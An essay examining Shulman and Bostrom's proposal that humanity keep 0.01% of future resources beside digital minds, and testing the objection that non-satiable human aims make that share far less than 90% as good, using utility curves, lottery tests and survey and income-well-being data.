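# Human aims that never have enough: an objection to giving humanity a small share beside digital minds

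## The small-share proposal and the objection to it

The small-share proposal would divide the resources of a far richer future world between humans and digital minds. A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and may have experiences or interests that matter morally. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) suggests that humans could keep about 0.01% of all resources, leave the rest to digital minds, and still do almost as well, by ordinary human standards, as if they had kept everything.

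The proposal relies on a familiar idea about wealth, that past some point more of it adds little to a human life. This idea fits food and housing better than some other things people care about. Someone may want civilization to keep spreading from star to star, or want a family line that never stops growing, or believe that every additional good life makes the world better. For a person with such aims, there may be no share large enough, and 0.01% may be much less generous than it first sounds.

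### Digital minds and super-beneficiaries

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes digital minds as largely hypothetical for now but estimates that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s. The estimate uses a loose definition based on traits that an observer can check, such as lasting goals, a stable personality and general intelligence, and leaves open whether such a system feels anything.

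Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, defined a digital mind more strictly, as a computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. In early 2025 they surveyed 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such a system is possible in principle, 20% that one would exist by 2030, and 50% by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably leans towards people who already take the subject seriously. The survey is decent evidence that informed people don't dismiss the idea, but only weak evidence of when such a system might exist.

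Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to be super-beneficiaries, their term for beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans can. (The idea descends from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains more from any sacrifice than others lose by it.) They list nine routes to this condition. Software can be copied quickly, so a population of digital minds could grow in months by as much as a human population grows in centuries. A digital mind needs no housing or medicine, and might live for a year on a small fraction of the energy a human body uses. On fast hardware, it could have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Its designers could leave out boredom and tolerance, which dull human pleasures, and might reach intensities of pleasure that no human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom think such pleasures may be possible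 because evolution favored intense pains more than intense pleasures, since an animal can lose its whole reproductive future in a few moments in a fire, whereas no single meal matters as much. And if well-being consists in getting what one wants, designers could build minds with wants that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Some of these routes matter only on particular theories of well-being, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that with so many of them, at least one is likely to work.

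David Mathers (2022), in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, points out that the first route on the list, copying, shows only that digital minds would be numerous. A large population can produce most of the world's well-being even if neither its members nor the population as a whole is especially efficient. Caviola and Saad's survey respondents were sceptical too. Their median estimate of the share of all digital well-being that would come from super-beneficiaries ten years after the first digital mind was 7.5%, and the most common answer was zero. But the survey defined a super-beneficiary as having a capacity for well-being more than 1,000 times a human's. A digital mind with only a human's capacity that ran on a hundredth of the resources would not meet that definition, but it would still be a super-beneficiary in Shulman and Bostrom's sense. Shulman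 and Bostrom are also writing about technological maturity, which could come long after the first decade. The survey therefore does little to weaken their proposal, which depends more on digital minds producing well-being efficiently than on individual minds having an enormous capacity for it.

### Three policies

Shulman and Bostrom note that, on a simple utilitarian view, humans ought to hand over everything to super-beneficiaries and let their own species perish once it is no longer useful. Few people hold that view, but milder principles also cause problems for humans. Suppose a state pays every person the same basic income and counts digital minds as persons. As digital minds multiply, the budget runs out, and the equal payment falls below what a human body needs to survive. Mathers replies that equal treatment need not mean equal payments, since many countries already pay disabled people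 more and hardly anyone calls that unfair. This reply protects human subsistence but doesn't settle who should get the vast remainder.

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing it:

- (A) Humans get 100% of resources.
- (B) Super-beneficiaries get 100% of resources.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%.

They then score policy C from two points of view. For a total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in them, C is about 99.99% as good as B. From "an ordinary human perspective", C "may also be 90+% as desirable" as A, because digital minds would make the world many orders of magnitude richer than it is today.

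The two scores have very different support. The utilitarian score is almost simple arithmetic, since taking a ten-thousandth of the resources away from the most efficient users removes about a ten-thousandth of the well-being. The human score is a judgment about what people want and how much of it money can buy. Shulman and Bostrom offer it tentatively ("may") and justify it in a single clause.

If both scores are right, the case for C is strong, particularly if the parties agree to it before anyone knows who will hold power. As a crude example, suppose that A and B are equally likely, that humans count B as worth nothing, and that the utilitarian counts A as worth almost nothing. Each side then faces a coin toss worth about half of its best outcome. A firm agreement on C gives one side at least 90% of the value of its best outcome and the other 99.99%. Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons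 to move probability from A and B to C. Doing so hedges against one's own moral view being mistaken, gives weight to the variety of moral views people hold, and suits parties who would otherwise have reason to fight. Even someone with no interest in fairness might accept it as realpolitik.

The bargain would be hard to keep, because humans would be a tiny, slow minority among highly capable machines, with property that others could put to better use. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement, but they worry about whether it is acceptable to engineer anyone's preferences for that purpose. To defend the human privilege itself, they point to other minorities that societies support at considerable cost, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

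The figure of 0.01% is an illustration, so an objection that worked only against that exact figure would not be worth much. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) repeat the three policies and the two scores, then tentatively suggest three minimum levels for humans, listed from the strongest case to the weakest, in their view. They suggest that everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life, that everybody should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and that humanity as a whole should control a significant fraction, for example 10%. With about eight billion people, a quadrillionth each comes to roughly 0.0008%, about a twelfth of humanity's share in policy C, while 10% is a thousand times the policy C share.

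### Where the 90% comes from

Much of the reasoning behind the human score appears in an earlier book chapter, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020, first version 2016). In it, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask how policy should change if machines come to far exceed human intelligence. One of the special circumstances they describe is "cornucopia", a sudden and enormous increase in wealth. They argue that a small fraction of total output could then come close to maxing out many values that have diminishing returns, where each extra unit of resources adds less than the one before.

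One of their earthly examples is a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for every human being, which would take just 5% of world output if output grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 level, only about six doublings. Another is foreign aid. When a state is poor, it makes little difference to the world whether it gives away 0.1% of its income or nothing. When a state is so rich that 0.1% would give everyone on Earth an excellent life, that choice matters enormously, while going from 0.1% to 10% might hardly matter. They also imagine a planner who cares mostly about people's wish for cheap meat and slightly about animals. In a poor economy, the planner permits factory farming. At middling levels of wealth, the decision depends on how much the planner cares about animals. In an extravagantly rich economy, the planner ends factory farming if they care about animals at all.

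Bostrom and colleagues call this ideal "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small positive quantity. In an ordinary economy one would want the powerful to be more generous, but in a cornucopia the priority is that they have at least some generosity. Policy C applies this idea with humans as the recipients.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend epsilon-magnanimity for "resource-satiable values", which a small part of a very large total would satisfy. They make no promises about values that absorb resources without limit. They also have in mind values that nobody directly opposes and that lose out today only because resources are scarce. They limit their claim about diminishing returns to reasonable brackets of spending.

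That restriction is missing from the 90+% score. The score is for "an ordinary human perspective" rather than "many values", and a perspective includes everything a person cares about. If all of that is resource-satiable, the score looks safe, perhaps even too low. If a substantial part of it isn't, the chapter on cornucopia doesn't support 90% or any other number.

Shulman and Bostrom infer from the size of the future economy that 0.01% of it might be 90% as good for humans as all of it, but Mathers complains that they never explain this inference. Presumably they mean that extra resources do little for people who already have a very high standard of living, but it is hard to be sure. Mathers adds that Bostrom expressed doubt about this in an earlier paper. "Astronomical Waste" allowed that a technologically advanced society might invent new and expensive ways for humans to reach very high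 levels of well-being, in which case large additional resources could make a large difference. As Mathers says, both papers are tentative and don't strictly contradict each other.

The complaint seems right. Great wealth guarantees that 0.01% of it is a large quantity, but whether that is nearly as good as ten thousand times more depends on what the wealth is for.

### A fixed fraction and a fixed amount

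Because policy C gives humans a fixed fraction of the total rather than a fixed amount, such as one planet or one galaxy, their holdings would grow whenever the total grew. At 0.01%, humans would together have as much as all of today's world output once total output had grown ten-thousandfold, a little over thirteen doublings from now.

Proposals for sharing the future often mix fixed amounts and fractions. Among the minimum levels that Bostrom and Shulman suggest, a fantastically good life for everybody is a fixed amount, set by the resources such a life requires. The quadrillionth per person and the 10% are fractions. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with different values could reach a future they all think excellent, gives an example where one group takes the Milky Way and another takes every other reachable galaxy. The first group's share is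 again a fixed amount.

If a finite amount of resources can satisfy an aim, it makes little difference whether humanity gets a fixed amount or a fraction of the total, as long as it is big enough. A fraction is plainly better for aims that always require more. Someone who wants human civilization to be larger each century than it was the century before could have that for a very long time with 0.01% of a growing total. The growth would eventually end, because a civilization starting from Earth can reach only a finite stock of matter and energy (its cosmic endowment), and the fraction would then be a fixed amount too. A fraction also doesn't help someone who wants humans to have more than others do, since the other 99.99% grows at the same rate.

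### The objection

Forethought argues that human aims that go on absorbing resources can be coherent, and that they need not be high-minded. A person might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves rather than 1,000. Another might collect galaxies the way people now collect coins, or want ever more shrines to their own image. Some might want galaxy-scale works of art that are bigger than a rival's.

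Today people mostly spend their money on needs such as rent, medicine and schooling rather than on such wishes. Forethought argues that great wealth changes this. As people grow richer, they satisfy the wants that fill quickly and spend more of each extra dollar on the wants with the slowest diminishing returns. The abundance that lets policy C satisfy every satiable aim would therefore leave only the non-satiable ones short of resources.

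An aim is linear if twice the resources is twice as good. If only human-held resources can serve a linear aim, then by that aim policy C is worth 0.01% of policy A, compared with Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 90% or more. A person who cared about nothing else would prefer any gamble with a better than one in ten thousand chance of A to a guarantee of C, so the argument for agreeing on C in advance would not persuade them. Hardly anyone has just one aim, but the example shows how much the proposal's appeal depends on the kinds of aims people have.

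As an argument, the objection has five premises:

1. Some humans have non-satiable aims, which more resources always fulfil better and for which no level counts as enough. This requires that real people hold such aims for their own sake, and don't simply want more because they have so far had too little.
2. What digital minds do with the other 99.99% does not serve those aims. For that to be true, the aim must refer to its holder (as in "that we do it" or "that the descendants be mine"), or consist in outdoing others, or concern something that digital minds would not bring about anyway.
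3. A small share therefore leaves the aims largely unfulfilled. Fulfilment at 0.01% has to lie far below fulfilment at 100%, which is a further condition, because an aim can go on gaining from extra resources while the gains shrink towards nothing.
4. Idealized humans, meaning people with full information, clear reasoning and ample time to reflect on what they value, would keep these aims. That holds only if the aims don't depend on factual mistakes, muddled thinking or motives that their holders would disown once they saw them plainly.
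5. The frustration of these aims counts against the arrangement. Here an unfulfilled aim has to be more than a private disappointment, and must give other people some reason to divide the resources differently.

The objection fully succeeds only if all five premises are true of the same aim. The total utilitarian wants as much well-being as possible, and no amount is enough, yet policy C scores 99.99% by that aim because digital minds produce the well-being whether or not humans own anything. A collector who wants more galaxies than a rival has an aim that digital minds certainly won't fulfil, but it is doubtful that this wish would survive much reflection, and more doubtful that anyone else should accommodate it. The objection could also succeed in part. If the first four premises are true of some aim and the fifth is not, then Shulman and Bostrom's 90+% is too high for people who have that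 aim, but nobody owes them a larger share for that reason.

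## What it means for an aim to satiate

Whether 0.01% of a very rich world is almost as good for humans as all of it depends on how soon, if ever, the value of their aims levels off as resources grow. People call an aim satiable when its value levels off, but the word covers several properties, and an aim can have one without the others.

### Four properties

Some aims can be completely fulfilled. One of Shulman and Bostrom's examples is a mind that wants a particular red button pressed at least once. After one press, more resources can't fulfil the aim any further. A person who wants to visit every country in the world has an aim like this.

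Many aims have diminishing returns. Most families get more out of their first bathroom than their second, and would get little from a fifth.

An aim has an upper bound if no amount of resources could raise its value above a certain level. A linear aim has no upper bound and no diminishing returns, so the billionth unit of resources adds as much value as the first.

Diminishing returns don't imply an upper bound. Suppose that x units of resources have a value of ln x, the natural logarithm of x. Every tenfold increase then adds about 2.3 points of value, so the ninety units between 10 and 100 add only as much as the nine units between 1 and 10. But value has no upper bound, because enough tenfold increases will take it past any level. People tend to treat diminishing returns, an upper bound and a point of complete fulfilment as a single property, perhaps because hunger has all three.

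An aim can have an upper bound on its value and still never be completely fulfilled. If the value of x units is 1 − 1/x, then 10 units give 0.9, 100 give 0.99 and 1,000 give 0.999. The value approaches 1 but never reaches it. More is always better, but eventually by so little that nobody would care, so such an aim is satiable for the purpose of dividing up the future.

An aim's upper bound can also be too far away to matter. Suppose the value of x units is x/(x + 1 trillion), which has diminishing returns and can never exceed 1. A person with 100 million units has reached only 0.01% of the bound, and the curve up to that point is almost a straight line. If that person's holdings fell to 10,000 units, they would lose 99.99% of the value they had, just as they would with a linear aim. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, the companion essay to *Convergence and Compromise*, uses the general fact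 behind this example: any smooth curve with diminishing returns is nearly straight over a short enough stretch.

An aim that can be completely fulfilled may also need more than the small share. Forethought imagines a multi-millionaire who wants to own every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. If each coin counts equally, each one adds the same value until the collection is complete, and more money adds nothing after that. That collector needs only a modest fortune. But suppose someone wants humans to settle half of all the galaxies that a civilization from Earth could affect. Forethought puts the total at about 20 billion, so a 0.01% share would be two million galaxies. That is plenty for someone who wants to fill the Milky Way, but only 0.02% of what it would take to settle half of the total.

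Aims can also be superlinear, meaning that twice the resources is more than twice as good. Forethought sets these aside as very implausible, partly because someone with such a view would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly faster. A small share would satisfy a superlinear aim even less than a linear one.

### Satiable principles and unsated consumers

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz distinguished satiable from insatiable principles. Huseby (2017), in *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons*, quotes his definition that a principle is satiable if its demands "can be perfectly met", after which nothing could satisfy it to a higher degree. Raz thought that the principle of making people happy is satiable and the principle of maximizing pleasure is not, as Edward (2022) explains in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles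 are satiable?* He criticized utilitarians for reading the happiness principle as if it were the pleasure principle. He also claimed that all the ideals at the foundation of morality and politics are "diminishing and satiable". Since he used both words, he presumably took them to describe different properties.

Raz's distinction depends on whether a principle can be completely fulfilled, not on how many resources that would take. It therefore classes an aim that follows the curve 1 − 1/x as insatiable, like a linear aim, although a small share would satisfy the two to very different degrees. Raz also applies the distinction to moral principles rather than to what individuals happen to want, but the same definition can be used for personal aims.

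Edward doubts that Raz can maintain his sweeping claim. In a later article, Raz discusses a lifeguard who sees three people drowning on one side and two on the other and can't reach both groups. Raz argues that there is reason to save all five, and that the lifeguard should save the three because this comes closer to doing everything there is reason to do. Edward replies that if there can be reason to do the impossible, Raz can't rule out fundamental principles that nobody could ever fully satisfy. The reply seems to confuse a demand that can't be met in the circumstances with one that has no point of completion. A second lifeguard would make it possible to save all five, but no number of lifeguards could complete a demand to maximize pleasure. A satiable aim can likewise require more than a particular share provides, as with the plan to settle half the galaxies.

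Huseby asks what exactly is satiable in the philosopher Liam Shields's principle that people should have sufficient autonomy. It could be autonomy itself, or it could be the principle that people should have enough of it. A principle of sufficiency is satiable by definition, even if the thing it concerns could always increase. The same distinction applies to human aims. There may be no limit to how well someone's grandchildren could live, but wanting them to live *well enough* is a satiable aim, while wanting them to live as well as possible might not be.

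Huseby also thinks that parts of autonomy are satiable only for practical purposes. People can be completely free from coercion, but they can always have more options, even if they would never choose the extra ones. If someone still enjoys having those options, Huseby suggests, the enjoyment is a different kind of benefit. In his admittedly unrealistic example, vitamin D gives a perfectly nourished person a nice tan, which is a benefit but not nourishment. So a very rich person who keeps finding uses for money may have satisfied their original aims and moved on to others.

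Economists routinely assume that consumers are never satiated. The simplest version of the assumption is that a consumer always prefers more of every good. A weaker version, local non-satiation, requires only that close to any combination of goods there is another that the consumer would prefer. A person may have had enough bread, as long as they would still like something else. The assumption is useful because it guarantees that consumers spend their whole budgets, which several standard theorems require.

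The economist's assumption that people always prefer more to less doesn't support the objection to the small share. A consumer whose value curve is 1 − 1/x is never satiated in this sense, but their value is already at 99.99% of its upper limit when x is 10,000. The assumption also covers only how people rank amounts. The curves 1 − 1/x, ln x and x all rank larger amounts above smaller ones, so consumers with these curves would make the same choices if there were no risk and nothing else to trade off. The small-share proposal depends on how much better the larger amount is, which can't be read from a ranking.

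### A worked example

Let W be the world's total resources per human, as a multiple of today's. If humans keep everything (policy A), the average person has W. If they keep 0.01% (policy C), the average person has W/10,000. Suppose W is 100 million, which is between 26 and 27 doublings of today's level. Policy C then makes the average person 10,000 times as rich as today, and policy A makes them 100 million times as rich.

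The table compares four people who all agree that more is better, with utility set to zero at today's level (W = 1).

| Utility of having W | Utility under C | Utility under A | C as a share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/W | 0.9999 | 0.99999999 | 99.99% |
| ln W | 9.21 | 18.42 | 50% |
| √W − 1 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| W − 1 | 9,999 | 99,999,999 | 0.01% |

Three of the four have diminishing returns, and their results range from 1% to 99.99%. So a defence of the small share depends on how fast the returns on human wants diminish, not just on whether they do. When wealth doubles, an extra dollar is worth a quarter of what it was worth before to the person with utility 1 − 1/W, half to the person with ln W, about 71% to the person with √W − 1, and the same as before to the person with a linear aim.

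The logarithmic case deserves a closer look, because its answer changes as the world gets richer. The share's value as a fraction of the whole is

ln(W/10,000) / ln W = (ln W − ln 10,000) / ln W = 1 − ln(10,000)/ln W.

In base-ten logarithms this is 1 − 4/log₁₀ W. At W = 10,000 the fraction is zero, because the share only gets people back to where they are today. It is a third at W = 1 million, half at 100 million and 80% at 10²⁰. It reaches the 90% that Shulman and Bostrom suggest at W = 10⁴⁰.

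That may be more than the universe can provide. The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, and Forethought counts about 10²² stars that a civilization from Earth could affect. If every one of them were as bright as the Sun and the human population stayed the same as today, capturing all the light would give a W of about 2 × 10³⁵. The small share would then be worth about 89% as much as everything. Energy is a crude measure of resources, since better technology gets more out of each unit, but the estimate favors Shulman and Bostrom. With resources on this cosmic scale, a person with logarithmic utility comes very close to their figure, but the same person falls far short of it in a world only 100 million times richer than ours.

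No amount of growth helps the person with utility √W − 1. The square root of a ten-thousandth of the resources is a hundredth of the square root of the whole, so the share is worth about 1% as much as the whole whether W is 100 million or 10⁴⁰. The same is true of any power of W. With utility W^a, the share is worth 10,000^(−a) of the whole once W is large. For that to be 90%, a would have to be about 0.011, which gives a curve so flat that it is hard to tell from a logarithm over any familiar range.

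At W = 100 million, curves of the form 1 − W^(−k), which never exceed 1, can also make the share worth 90% of the whole. Because 100 million is the square of 10,000, the share's fraction of the whole simplifies to 1/(1 + 10,000^(−k)), which equals 0.9 when k is about 0.24. Each doubling of wealth then has to reduce the value of another dollar to about 42% of what it was. With the logarithm, each doubling reduces it to 50%, and the share is worth only half of the whole. A fairly small difference in how quickly extra money loses its value to people therefore determines whether the result supports Shulman and Bostrom.

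### Where zero is

All these percentages depend on setting utility to zero at today's level of resources. As Shulman and Bostrom note in another context, in the standard theory of choice, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, we can add any constant to a person's utilities, or multiply them all by a positive constant, without changing any of the person's choices. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. "90% as desirable" has no meaning until we choose what counts as 0%.

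If the person with logarithmic utility sets zero at a hundredth of today's resources, which would be dire poverty, policy C is worth 60% of policy A instead of 50%. If they expect to become a thousand times richer in any case and set zero there, policy C is worth only 20% of policy A. Even for the person with utility 1 − 1/W, setting zero at a thousand times today's level lowers the figure from 99.99% to 90%, because at that level they already have almost all the value that money can add to their life. The linear result hardly changes.

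The most consequential choice is whether to put extinction at zero. Forethought does this, with the best future that humanity could feasibly reach at 1. This scale is reasonable for judging whole futures and may be close to what Shulman and Bostrom had in mind, since humans could well die out if digital minds received everything (policy B). But on this scale, much of policy C's score can come simply from humans surviving. Take someone who thinks extinction is as far below today's world as policy A is above it. If their utility above today's level is logarithmic, policy C scores 75%. If it is linear, policy C still scores 50%, although a ten-thousandth of the resources gives them only a ten-thousandth of the improvement they would get under policy A.

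A high score can therefore mean that 0.01% is nearly as good as everything, or only that it is far better than death. Setting zero at today's level is more informative for the objection about aims that never have enough, because it leaves out the value of survival, which nearly everybody wants and a small share can easily secure.

### The lottery test

One way to find a person's utilities is to offer them gambles. In Forethought's version, the person compares a certain future with a lottery that gives the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. The value of the certain future is the *p* at which the person finds the two equally attractive. If Shulman and Bostrom's 90% is on a scale where extinction is zero, it describes a person who is indifferent between policy C for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of policy A and a 10% chance of human extinction.

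The percentages in the worked example mean the same thing, except that the losing ticket leaves the world as it is today. The person with logarithmic utility would give up policy C for any chance of policy A better than 50%, and the person with square-root utility would do so for any chance better than about 1%. A person with a linear aim cares only about the expected amount of resources, so their break-even chance is one in ten thousand.

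Whether people with a linear aim find policy C attractive therefore depends on how likely they think humans are to keep everything without an agreement. If they put the chance at 1%, holding out is worth a hundred times as much to them as signing. If they put it at one in a million, signing is worth a hundred times as much as holding out. People with a linear aim can still be bargained with, but their choice is extremely sensitive to small differences in this estimate.

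Bostrom and colleagues use a small lottery to argue that people have diminishing returns to power. They think most people would much rather be sure of having power over one life, their own, than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. The expected number of lives is the same, so this preference does indicate diminishing returns. But these occur where we would most expect them, between control of one's own life and control of nine others. We can infer little from this about how the same people would compare ten million lives with a hundred million.

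Forethought describes a much larger lottery, in which the choice is between a guaranteed utopia that never spreads beyond our solar system and a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. If value is linear in resources and the utopia occupies one star out of 10²², the gamble is about 10¹⁷ times as good as the guarantee, even if the utopia makes the best possible use of its star. Most people would surely take the guarantee, and Forethought considers favoring the gamble a serious problem for linear views. It adds that someone could believe the gamble has more value and still accept a rule against taking such gambles. People's choices in a lottery are therefore good evidence about the shape of their aims, but not proof.

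Attitudes to risk can also complicate the lottery test. Someone might sincerely believe that 2,000 good years are exactly twice as good as 1,000 and still refuse to stake 1,000 years on a coin toss because they dislike risk. The test would classify them as having diminishing returns, though they might object that it measures their attitude to risk rather than their values. This objection doesn't matter for predicting whether they would agree to policy C, since disliking risk is as good a reason to agree as any other. It matters more for judging how much they would lose by agreeing. By their own account, a tenth of the years would be a tenth as good, even if they were glad to avoid the gamble.

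### Linear aims that concern only oneself

Selfish aims can be linear too. Forethought accepts the usual view that, typically, returns to selfish spending diminish quickly, while returns to altruistic spending diminish slowly or not at all. But some of its examples, such as the 2,000 years of bliss and the galaxy collection, are selfish and linear.

The example about years works only if the second thousand years are as good as the first and take as many resources to provide. If the later years were duller, returns would diminish even if each year took the same resources. If later years took more and more resources, the aim could be linear in years without being linear in resources. The example of the galaxy collector requires only that each galaxy count for as much as the last, because this person wants the resource itself.

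Biology currently blocks most such aims. As Shulman and Bostrom say, humans can live only so long and feel only so much joy. A billionaire who would like ten thousand more years can't buy them. Shulman and Bostrom expect that a digital mind, which runs on a computer, could buy faster hardware and gain subjective time almost in proportion to the cost, until speeds approached the limits of technology. They also think that people whose minds had been uploaded to computers could enjoy at least some of the advantages of digital minds. Money may do so little for rich people today partly because of what is on sale, so returns to selfish spending could diminish more slowly once there is more to buy.

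Suppose a person wants as many blissful copies of themselves as possible (another of Forethought's examples), and each copy costs as much as supporting one average person today. At W = 100 million, an average person's part of the small share would pay for 10,000 copies, while under policy A the same person could have had 100 million. Most of us would consider 10,000 copies more than enough, but if each copy matters equally, that is a ten-thousandth of what was possible.

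Forethought shows that such aims make sense, but not that people have them. The lottery test suggests that linear aims about one's own lifespan are probably uncommon. Someone with such an aim would have to prefer a 51% chance of 2,000 blissful years, with immediate death otherwise, to a guarantee of 1,000, which few people seem likely to do. A galaxy collector who staked half the collection on a slightly favorable bet would be easier to understand, because nothing they needed would be at risk.

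No absolute quantity of resources can secure an aim to outdo other people. If every human's holdings shrink by the same factor, the ranking among humans stays the same. So a person who only wants grander galactic art than their human rivals has no reason to prefer policy A to policy C. But if the rival is a digital mind with part of the other 99.99%, moving to policy C could be disastrous.

A linear aim can matter a great deal even if it is weak. Suppose that a person's utility from comfort, health and the like is 1 − 1/W, and that they also have a faint wish to collect galaxies, worth an extra millionth of a point for each additional multiple of today's resources. At today's level, an extra dollar does a million times more for their comfort than for their collection, so their spending would not reveal the wish. An extra dollar does equally much for both aims at W = 1,000, and more for the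 collection beyond that. At W = 100 million, policy A gives this person 1 point from comfort and 100 points from galaxies. Policy C gives them almost the whole point from comfort but only 0.01 of a point from galaxies, so it is worth about 1% of policy A. Forethought similarly observes that a bargain made now might give such people most of what they want with few resources, but a bargain made once they were already very rich would not.

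The result depends on the assumption that the person trades comfort against galaxies at a fixed rate, however many galaxies they already have. Someone could instead limit how much the hobby can matter to them overall. If comfort accounts for 99% of what matters to them, and the largest possible collection for the remaining 1%, policy C is worth about 99% of policy A, and the linear aim hardly makes a difference. Both kinds of person might spend money in exactly the same way today.

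## How much people say they want, and how they behave

Researchers can learn a little more about limitless wishes from surveys than from people's spending, because they can ask what people would want if money, luck and even biology were no obstacle. Most respondents name a limit, often a modest one. But the questions are nearly always about the respondent's own life, and the most demanding aims are probably about something else, such as a people, a faith or the world.

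### Ideal lives

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life". They had people choose between hypothetical lotteries with equal odds, so that nobody would worry about the long hours or crimes that a fortune might require (Bain, 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*). The prizes ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the one before, and the largest would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. If everyone always wanted more, everyone would have picked the top prize, but between 8% and 39% did, depending on the country. In 86% of the countries, most people picked $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most picked $1 million or less.

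A small share of a very rich world could cover such sums. Invested at 5%, $10 million yields $500,000 a year, very roughly 40 times the world's current output per person. If humans divided 0.01% of all resources equally, everyone could have that income once the world was about 400,000 times as rich per human as it is now (between 18 and 19 doublings). Giving everyone the income from the $100 billion prize would require a world about four billion times as rich per human as today's, which is still a tiny fraction of what the reachable stars could supply.

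People who picked a smaller prize turned down free money. Even a person with utility 1 − 1/W, who gains almost nothing from extra wealth beyond a certain point, would have taken the $100 billion. So either these people's wants stop more abruptly than any curve in the worked example, or they expected great wealth to do them harm. By the same reasoning, picking the top prize shows only that someone thought more money would be at least slightly better, not that they have a linear aim.

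Some of them may also have wanted to be richer than everyone else. Bain and Bongiorno found that people who picked the top prize tended to be younger city dwellers who valued power, success and independence. They were also more likely to say they would use the money to help others, although Bain reports that they didn't rank helping others higher among their values. Helping others takes a fortune today because so many people are poor. If 0.01% of resources gave every human a large income, much of that reason for wanting $100 billion would disappear.

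In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) asked people to choose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. They surveyed 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, then another 5,650 in 27. The average ideal was mostly between 70 and 80. In the first survey, more than a third of people wanted perfect health, but fewer than one in ten wanted maximum happiness, which the scale described as "only happiness, no sadness ever". When people could choose any IQ, the average choice was 123, after the researchers capped a few extremely high answers.

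These moderate answers are weaker evidence of satiation than they look. Someone who declines a life without sadness may think the best life includes some grief, and still want that life to be as good, or as long, as possible. The question about lifespan avoids this problem because it had no upper limit and people could write "forever". In the first survey, the median ideal lifespan was 90 years with normal ageing. When people imagined having a magic pill that gave eternal youth, the median rose to 120 years, and 29.3% wrote "forever".

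Of the aims in these surveys, living forever comes closest to being plainly non-satiable. If each year of life takes the same resources, and nothing else ends the life sooner, 0.01% of the resources supports 0.01% of the years. It is hard to know how seriously to take this aim, since 0.01% of the cosmic endowment could support every living human for longer than any respondent is likely to have imagined. Some people who wrote "forever" may have meant only that they never want to be made to die.

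The pill also shows how much the answers depend on what people think is possible. In the second survey it raised the median ideal lifespan from 90 to 500 years in Spain, but only from 85 to 100 in Hong Kong. Hornsey and colleagues point out that the overall ideal IQ was about 30% above the existing average, and the overall ideal lifespan with the pill was about 50% above it. If people set their ideals by adding something to what is normal, those ideals could rise as the normal level rises, and we couldn't infer from a limit of $10 million in 2022 where the limit will be in a world of uploaded minds and thousand-year lives.

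A person's ideal for their own life also reveals little about their other aims. Someone could be happy with $1 million and still want their religion to reach every inhabited planet. Hornsey and colleagues also asked respondents about ideals for their own country, including its morality, creativity and technology, and average answers again fell well short of the maximum. But a question about how creative a society should be doesn't cover how large it should be, how far it should spread or how long it should last.

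### Income and well-being

In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of US residents. They concluded that day-to-day emotional well-being stops improving at an income of about $75,000 a year, but that people's overall evaluation of their lives keeps rising with income above that level.

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau. He collected 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, whose phones prompted them at random moments to rate how they felt on a continuous scale. Average well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of income, and the slope was almost identical above and below $80,000. Killingsworth suspected that the earlier plateau came from the yes-or-no questions in the Gallup survey. Even in the poorest group, over 70% of answers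 about positive feelings were already at the top of the scale, which left little room for richer people to score higher.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with Mellers. *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) found that well-being levelled off at an income of around $100,000, but only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people, who may be left with miseries that money can't relieve, such as bereavement. Among the happiest 30%, well-being rose faster above $100,000 than below it. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, doubts even the limited plateau, because the 2023 analysis took the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it from the new data, and fitted separate lines on either side that didn't have to meet.

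Killingsworth has since compared ordinary earners with groups of millionaires and members of the Forbes 400 list of the richest Americans. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires?*, life satisfaction averaged just above 4 on a 7-point scale among people with low incomes and close to 6 among the wealthiest. The gap in satisfaction between the wealthy and middle earners was larger than the gap between middle earners and the poor. The comparison combines data from separate studies and doesn't prove that money caused the difference.

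A logarithmic relationship counts against the claim that a small share is worth 90% of everything. In the worked example, where the world is 100 million times as rich per human, the small share is worth only half as much as the whole. The well-being data allow a rough version of the same calculation in points of happiness. Killingsworth and colleagues found a difference of about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, or about 1.2 points per doubling. If that rate continued, policy C, the small share, would add about 16 points, and policy A, keeping everything, would add about 33.

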